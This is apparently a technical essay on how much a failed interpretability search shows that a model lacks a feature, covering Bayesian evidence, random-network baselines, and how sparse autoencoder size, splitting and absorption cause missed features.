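| Detection rate | Probability of presence after a find | Probability of presence after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
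| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At a detection rate of 0.95 the two outcomes are equally informative. In general, a find multiplies the odds of presence by $d/f$, and a null multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. For a search that does better than chance, a little algebra shows that the find changes the odds more whenever

$$1 - d > f$$

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one when the search misses present features more often than it reports absent ones. Failure is then the more likely outcome to begin with, and a result that was already likely can't change our beliefs much. For example, if a feature is equally likely to be present or absent, and the search has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05, it finds nothing 67.5% of the time.

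The philosopher Sober, writing in 2009 about absence of evidence, also measures the strength of evidence by a ratio of probabilities like these. His central example is fossils of intermediate species. If few organisms fossilise, most intermediate species would leave no known fossil even if they had existed. Failing to find a fossil is then almost as likely if the species existed as if it did not, so it is only slight evidence that the species never existed.

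*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800, and only a 5% chance of detecting a clinically worthwhile difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. By the usual convention, a trial also has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference, so this one belongs in the first row of the table. Neither its null result nor a significant one could have been evidence about whether a difference of that size existed.

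The prior also matters, and it can make a null result look stronger than it is. If a reader starts out 90% sure that a small model has some feature, a null from a search with a detection rate of 0.6 lowers this to 79%. A reader who starts at 10% ends at about 4%. The second reader has good reason to believe the feature is absent, but had most of that confidence before the search. This can easily happen with small models, because theories of limited capacity already give some reason to expect missing features.

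Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even though they had little hope of finding any. Brewer argues that these appeals are useful because they lead researchers to investigate auxiliary hypotheses. A null result from a small model can be useful in the same way if it prompts someone to check whether the dictionary was too small or the texts too narrow. That is a reason to keep looking, but under Bayes' rule the null result itself is still weak evidence that the feature is absent.

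### Several nulls from similar tools

An obvious remedy for a weak null result is to search again with a different method. Suppose three searches each have a detection rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent. Three null results then multiply the odds that the feature is present by $(0.4/0.95)^3$, or about 0.075. Starting from an even prior, the probability of presence drops to 0.07, which seems like strong evidence of absence.

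The calculation fails if the searches miss for the same reason. Suppose that 30% of the features of interest, when present, have a form that none of the three tools can read, and that each tool finds 86% of the others. Each still has an overall detection rate of 0.6. But the probability that all three miss a present feature is now

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.14^3 \approx 0.30$$

instead of $0.4^3 = 0.064$. The probability of presence after three nulls is 0.26. One null had already brought it down to 0.30 and a second to 0.26, so the third added nothing. More searches of the same kind wouldn't help either, because nearly all the remaining probability belongs to features that these tools can't see.

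Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't tell them apart. Only a magnet does. Somebody who reported the first three as negative tests for magnetism would have no more evidence than somebody who had run no tests.

Interpretability tools share many causes of failure. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are both designed to find directions, so both can miss a feature that the model represents in another way. Two dictionaries trained on the same web text may both lack a latent for something that rarely occurs there, and every method fails if the researcher's prompts never activate the feature. Null results from a dictionary with 16,000 latents, one with 32,000 and a linear probe on the same layer and texts are therefore much weaker evidence of absence than three independent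 null results. To combine them, a researcher would need to know how often the tools miss the same features.

Counting null results can mislead even when the searches are independent. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. The pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but only five trials had significant results, so a majority vote would have gone against the drugs. Even that count favoured an effect, because if the drugs had done nothing, only about one of the 24 trials should have reached significance by chance. Similarly, if a feature turns up in 5 of 24 searches that each have a 5% false positive rate, that is evidence that it is present and hard to detect.

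### Bounding an effect instead of denying it

Some null results concern a measured quantity, such as a probe's accuracy or the change in output when researchers remove a direction. In these cases, researchers can use statistics to say more than "we found no effect". Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect) can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. He recommends equivalence tests and intervals for showing that there is no meaningful effect, and likelihood ratios or Bayes factors for comparing no effect at all with some effect.

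In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a bound, $\Delta$, below which an effect would be too small to matter. The researcher tests two hypotheses, that the effect is at least $\Delta$ and that it is at most $-\Delta$. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the effect lies within the bound. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval falls entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

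Suppose a probe is right on 52% of 400 new sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and the researcher has decided that an advantage of less than 5 percentage points is negligible. The advantage is not statistically significant in an ordinary test. But its 90% interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so it could still be larger than 5 points, and the equivalence test fails too. The experiment was too small to settle whether the advantage is negligible. With 2,000 sentences and the same accuracy, the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. The probe now does detectably better than guessing, so it would be wrong to report that nothing was found, but the researcher can conclude that the advantage is smaller than 5 points.

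Researchers have to choose the equivalence bound before they see the data, and they have to justify it. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a study that called removing children's adenoids ineffective against ear infections, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. An equivalence test with a bound of 10 percentage points would not have supported that conclusion.

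Comparisons between model sizes need the same care. *Interaction effect*, a guide to analysing differences between groups, warns that a significant effect in an experimental group and a non-significant one in a control group do not show that the control group has no effect. Suppose, similarly, that a probe scores 58% on a large model and 54% on a small one, with 400 sentences for each. Only the first score is significantly above 50%, but this doesn't show that the feature is absent from the small model. The right test is of the difference between the scores, which is 4 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so these data don't even establish that the two models differ.

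A related bound applies to inputs. If an event does not occur in $n$ random samples, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be $(1 - 3/n)^n \approx 0.05$. *Missing data as data* recommends this "rule of three" for judging how far an absence of evidence can count as evidence of absence. A researcher who checks 10,000 random texts and never sees a feature active can conclude with 95% confidence that it is active in fewer than 3 texts in 10,000, assuming the tool detects every occurrence. If the tool detects only 60% of occurrences, the limit rises to 5 in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a feature that is active on one token in a million, the researcher would need to check about three million tokens.

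None of these methods corrects for a tool that can't detect the feature. With enough sentences, an equivalence test can show that a linear probe gains almost nothing on a given layer, but another tool might still find the feature there.

### Finds in networks that have learned nothing

Successful searches can also be wrong, which is the main objection to the asymmetry. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified parts of its brain as predictive of the emotions shown, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no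 relevant mechanism.

The quantifier argument partly explains why this happens. If one example is enough to establish presence, every extra layer or direction that a researcher examines is another chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent places with a false positive rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Suppose the whole search would detect a real feature 95% of the time, and the feature is initially as likely to be present as absent. A positive result then raises the probability that it is present from 50% to only 60%, while a negative result lowers it to 12%, so the failed search is now the stronger evidence. A stricter threshold in each place would bring the overall false positive rate back to 5%, but the search would miss more real features.

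Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove every dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether film reviews were positive, using activations from BERT, an older language model, and from 100 copies of it with random weights. On the trained model, probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. To test whether training explained this, they calculated

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{100 + 1}$$

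and found no layer where the trained model was significantly better than the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can presumably learn for itself which words are favourable.

Another of their experiments had a more encouraging result. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on the places' names. The token embeddings, before any layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. Activations from the trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the last layer they explained far more than the random baseline. So the embeddings accounted for much of the original result, but training the layers had added something.

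Failing to beat a random network is also a null result, so it doesn't show that a feature is absent. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech, but Méloux and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the random copies have it too. In the film-review test, the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies, and a more sensitive test might have confirmed it.

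Dictionaries have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies with randomised weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings, and on the models as they were before training. For 100 latents sampled from each dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation based on texts that activated the latent, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise at every occurrence, and scores fell close to chance. Apparently, giving each token a consistent vector is enough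 to produce scores above chance.

The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models. Random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones well. High scores are therefore somewhat better evidence of learned features in small models than in large ones, at least by this measure.

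Heap and colleagues also measured whether each latent fired on a few particular tokens or on many. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly fired on one or a few. A latent that fires only on "bridge" is easy to explain and score, and the explanation is correct even in a random network, but the latent isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about bridges. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't establish that sparse autoencoders find learned features in trained models, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

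These results weaken some presence claims much more than others. The claim that a linear probe can read sentiment from a given layer was also true of the random copies of BERT, so the probe's accuracy didn't support the stronger claim that the model had learned to compute sentiment. Méloux and colleagues list this as a separate kind of failure, where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. A search's false positive rate therefore depends on the claim being tested. It may be almost zero for the claim that information is in the activations and very high for the claim that training put it there. Heap and colleagues scored randomly chosen latents and did not search random networks for a named abstract concept, so their result gives no false positive rate for that kind of search.

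### How far the asymmetry survives

A failed search is not always weaker evidence than a successful one. When a search covers many layers and its results go unchecked, a single high score may be weaker evidence that a feature is present than a null result would be that it is absent. Null results can also be strong evidence in themselves. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of a leading medical journal and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied a great deal. Larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

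But a find gives researchers a candidate to test. They can try a proposed direction on new texts, compare it with random networks, and change it to see whether the output shifts as predicted. The earlier search over 20 places had a detection rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.64. Suppose the researchers add an independent check that 90% of real features pass and only 10% of false alarms do. The detection rate falls to 0.855 and the false positive rate to 0.064. A find that passes the check now raises an even prior to 0.93 instead of 0.60, while any other outcome lowers it to 0.13, about the same as before. With this one extra experiment, a successful search is again more informative than a failed one. Changing the model's activations excludes many of the simpler errors, but it isn't a perfect check, since Méloux and colleagues cite flexible causal methods that produce explanations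 even for random networks.

Researchers can't test a null result this way because they have no candidate feature to examine. To strengthen it, they have to search more places with tools that fail for different reasons, or measure how often their search finds features they know to be present. Either usually takes more work than checking one direction. In a typical report that a feature appears only in larger models, the researchers may have checked the large model's feature in several ways, while the claim about the small model rests on a search with an unknown detection rate. If that rate was 0.2, a reader who began with even odds should still give the small model a 46% chance of having the feature.

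## Dictionary size and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues came close to measuring a detection rate for one kind of concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, so the model clearly had information about them. But in their largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Anyone relying on the dictionary alone would have concluded that the model had no feature for about 13 of the 32 boroughs.

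Their three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all used the residual stream halfway through the model. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that ended with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained each latent from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as the main thing the latent responded to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists and "especially" Richard Feynman barely qualified, while one that mentioned physicists of that period "such as" Feynman did not.

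A search under this rule can miss an existing latent, for example because it was only the sixth strongest or its explanation was too general. The 60% therefore reflects the search rule as well as the dictionary. If the model has a feature for every borough, the search detected about 60% of them, so failing to find a particular borough's feature would be only modest evidence that the feature is absent.

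### How rare a concept a dictionary can reach

Templeton and colleagues then examined which concepts get a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept was a single word with few other common meanings, and the words varied widely in frequency. To estimate the frequency, they counted how often the name appeared, with a space on either side, in text like that used to train the dictionaries. (This overcounts elements such as lead, whose name is also a common verb.)

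Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those that it mentioned rarely or never did not. The threshold was similar in all four categories, and it depended on how many latents were alive. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of its own latent was slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

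$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. The last column of the table lists thresholds calculated from the formula, so the true thresholds are at slightly lower frequencies.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it appears about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
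| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many of its latents are dead. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. Under that law, if a dictionary learns the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

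Better training can keep most latents alive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead by the same test. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This left about 15 million latents alive, more than in the dictionary of 34 million. A null result is therefore easier to judge if the number of live latents is reported along with the dictionary's total size. That number still depends on the sample of tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 60% chance of never firing in 10 million, so the usual test will count many latents for very rare concepts as dead.

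A dictionary for a small model may have only about 16,000 alive latents. By the rule, it has an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that appears once in 16,000 tokens, or about eight times in a novel of 130,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in a million tokens is about 60 times rarer. The dictionary will probably have no latent for that concept even if the model represents it, so failing to find one is little evidence that the feature is absent. To have an even chance of finding one, researchers would need about a million alive latents, far more than Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had.

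The rule can also produce a false trend across model sizes. Suppose researchers give each model a dictionary 16 times as large as the model's width, and nearly all the latents stay alive. A model of width 512 gets 8,192 latents, and one of width 4,096 gets 65,536. A concept that appears once in 25,000 tokens is then about three times too rare for the first dictionary but more than twice as common as the second requires. It would probably seem to emerge with scale even if both models represented it equally well. Dictionaries of equal size avoid this problem but put the larger model at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, so a dictionary of fixed size leaves more of a larger model's activations unexplained.

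These calculations apply the rule far outside the conditions it came from. The rule is based on one layer of one large model, and the smallest dictionary behind it had about 64 times as many latents as the 16,000 in the example. The concepts were all everyday or scientific nouns, so the rule may not hold for something like sarcasm, whose frequency nobody can estimate by searching for a word. Gao and colleagues offer some support from GPT-2 small. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, they found the single latent that best predicted the labels. These latents generally predicted better in larger dictionaries. This suggests that larger dictionaries recover more known features in small models too, but it does not test the link with frequency.

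### Two reasons for caution about a missing latent

The first of Templeton and colleagues' two caveats is about training data. They trained the dictionaries on a mix of text very similar to the text used to train Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in the dictionaries' training data was also rare in the model's. The latents could be missing because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of the concept, or because the model was and therefore represents the concept poorly.

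If a small model's dictionary has no latent for a rare concept, either the model lacks the feature or the dictionary missed it. Both are plausible, because the quantization model predicts that small models lack rarely useful skills, and the threshold rule predicts that dictionaries lack latents for rare concepts. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by training a second dictionary on text in which the concept is common. If a latent then appears, the feature was probably in the model all along, because the model has not changed.

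A concept can also be represented in the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations without having a latent of its own. One latent might respond to large cities that are not capitals, and another to places in New York state. Neither would count as a latent for New York City, but together they would identify it. Some of the missing London boroughs may be represented this way, and a search that examines latents one at a time would miss them.

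Adding latents without adding training text may not be enough to find rare concepts. An autoencoder may need a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, just as a model may need for a rare skill. If so, Templeton and colleagues reason, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

### How training divides up the latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why dictionaries would learn common concepts first, and when they might fail to learn rare ones even as they grow. They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among the features in the activations. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, training minimises

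$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is active. The loss splits up this neatly only if each latent responds to a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Both assumptions fail to some extent in real dictionaries, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off. Without a latent, a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it is active. With one latent, the dictionary reconstructs the feature perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. A second latent for the same feature would not reduce the loss further. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, its first latent reduces the expected loss per token by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and three features that are active on 10%, 1% and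 0.1% of tokens, the reductions are 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. A dictionary with two latents would cover the first two features and omit the third, although all three are in the activations. In general, a dictionary with $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features. The quantization model of Michaud et al. uses the same arithmetic, with parameters in place of latents.

Some features span several dimensions, such as the day of the week represented as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold because its values form a curve or surface. When they trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, a few latents were enough for a rough reconstruction, but adding more continued to reduce the loss slightly. Each latent then covered a shorter arc, and the circle could use dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving. A common feature like this could use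 latents that would otherwise have represented rare features.

To work out how much this matters, they assume that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it gets more latents. A large $\beta$ means that a few latents are enough for a feature. A small $\beta$ means that the loss continues to fall slowly over thousands of latents. At the best division, moving one latent from any feature to another would bring no gain, which gives

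$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The number of features with at least one latent, $D(N)$, then grows in one of two ways:

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\[4pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds ten times as many features. If $\beta < \alpha$, it finds less than ten times as many, and the share of latents that go to new features shrinks as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the number of features found grows as the number of latents to the power 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features.

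A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97% of the latents went to the manifold. Those latents would all be alive, so counting alive latents would greatly overstate how many features the dictionary had found.

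Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. The case for concern comes from toy manifolds shaped like hollow spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the autoencoder could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But in a hollow sphere, the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, apparently because the autoencoder had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis.

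They also examined dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Latents that tile the same manifold should have very similar directions, but few latents in these dictionaries had a near-duplicate. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with near-duplicates, and in the one dictionary they checked further, the near-duplicates were dead. This is mild evidence against large-scale tiling.

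Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked the latents in two of the Gemma dictionaries by firing frequency and found that frequency scales with rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. From this they infer an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their own formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which would suggest that discovery keeps up with dictionary size. Latents also may not correspond one-to-one with features, so the firing rates of latents are a poor guide to how common the features are.

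The threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet can't settle the question either. In the scaling model, the rarest feature a dictionary finds has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the first regime and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the second. The observed threshold fell roughly as $1/N$, which fits either regime if the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is close to zero.

### New latents and finer ones

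Even without manifolds, a larger dictionary does not use all its extra latents for new concepts. Often a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco latent in the smallest split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But Templeton and colleagues also found earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest.

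In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tell the two cases apart with a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

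Leask and colleagues ran most of their experiments on eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they compared the direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose best match was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added to the smaller dictionary, so they classed these as novel. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match above 0.7 in the smallest.

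One of the 657 novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Reconstruction error was higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, by 0.589 for the smallest dictionary and by 0.293 for the dictionary that had the latent. The average over all 657 latents showed a similar pattern.

Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so GPT-2 itself can't explain the difference. Anyone who found no "make sure" latent in the smallest dictionary and concluded that GPT-2 small had no feature for it would have been wrong. Researchers would normally use a dictionary with far more than 768 latents for such a claim, but Leask and colleagues found novel latents at each larger size they tested up to 12,288, and the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304. The count of 657 is approximate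 because the cut-off is a rule of thumb. Leask and colleagues set it at 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B.

The evidence so far favours larger dictionaries, but Leask and colleagues found a reason why a larger dictionary might lose latents for general features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, although it has no latent for blue or for square. A researcher who searched the larger dictionary for "blue" would find three latents that each respond to one blue shape, and might conclude that the model had no general feature for the colour.

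To test whether real latents are combinations like this, they trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E and a few others. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, but they explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

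Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They tested two models, using dictionaries far smaller than Templeton and colleagues'.

### Whether larger dictionaries keep what smaller ones find

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They assume a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list. They call these directions atoms. From this assumption they derive that a dictionary recovers more of the atoms as it grows, beginning with the most common, and keeps those it already had. They call this the recovery principle.

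In the formal version, a dictionary of $m$ latents that uses up to $K$ of them at once, and whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, recovers every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe if it is common compared with all the atoms beyond the $m$-th put together. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, the number of atoms it covers grows only as $m^{1/3}$, so a dictionary has to be 1,000 times larger to guarantee ten times as many. In their own simulations, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the atoms. Still, the theorem does not rule out missing most of the rare ones.

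The theory also gives a different account of splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only one latent for them, that latent will mix all three and fire on every pet. With two, the best choice is one latent for dogs and one for cats, each with the pet direction mixed in, and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so the general pet latent returns. A parent feature should therefore disappear at some intermediate dictionary size and come back at a larger one.

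Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and matched directions across dictionaries using the same cut-off of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. When they matched latents by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

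They also saw a parent feature, the prefix "a", vanish and return. Its children included "ab", "ap" and "as". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired, in dictionaries for one of the two models.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

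At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those inputs in place of the general one. Someone searching only that dictionary could have wrongly concluded that the model had no feature for the general prefix, although both a smaller and a larger dictionary had a latent for it. But dictionary size may not be the cause. The smaller dictionaries could use only 32 latents per text, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Across three sets of nested concepts (prefixes, places and species), average recovery was highest at one of the two largest sizes, for both broad and narrow concepts.

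The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Leask and colleagues count how many of a larger dictionary's latents are new, while Peng and colleagues count how many of a smaller dictionary's latents survive, and both numbers can be high. The papers do disagree about combined latents such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues attribute these to the sparsity penalty and think adding latents won't separate them. Peng and colleagues expect them to separate if the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can be active at once. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44 while dictionary size grew 128-fold, so their results don't test that prediction.

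A dictionary's contents also depend on its training text. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% with principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, and they take the higher overlap as support for the theory. But at least 41% of the latents in one dictionary still had no match in another of the same size for the same embedding model, so a null result from either dictionary would partly reflect its training text.

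Peng and colleagues name residual streams, where most searches for features in language models take place, as a natural next step. A residual stream holds one vector per token rather than one per text, so the number of features active at once could be quite different. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that their shared latents are features of the model, since two dictionaries trained by the same method could contain the same errors. If the recovery principle holds for small language models, a latent missing from one dictionary may turn up in a larger one. Until researchers test this, they would do better to search dictionaries of several sizes than to rely on the largest, which may have split a general concept into narrower ones.

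## Misses that a larger dictionary does not cure

Searching dictionaries of several sizes helps when a concept was too rare for a small dictionary or when a larger one has split it. Other misses are not caused by a shortage of latents. Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries grow, and the others depend on how many latents may be active at once, the training text, and the random initial weights.

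### Absorption

A latent can represent a general concept but fail to fire on particular examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But the latent doesn't fire on "short", a word the model can spell. Instead, another latent that responds to variants of "short" fires, and its direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

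The sparsity penalty causes this miss. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $p$ the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short". The word "short" always activates both features, so its activation is $p + c$. If the dictionary has one latent for each feature, both fire at strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Both arrangements reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The "starts with S" latent then must not fire on "short". Its encoder can achieve this with the weights $p - c$, which give 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$.

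Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, a dictionary with four latents learned all of them correctly. But when one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The other two latents were unaffected.

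In Gemma, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

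A search that uses only one or two prompts can easily miss a latent that fails to fire on some words. Someone who looked only at the latents active on "short" would find none for its first letter, although the dictionary has one. Testing many words would reveal the latent and show how often it fails to fire.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Adding latents, which usually helps with rare concepts, therefore makes absorption worse.

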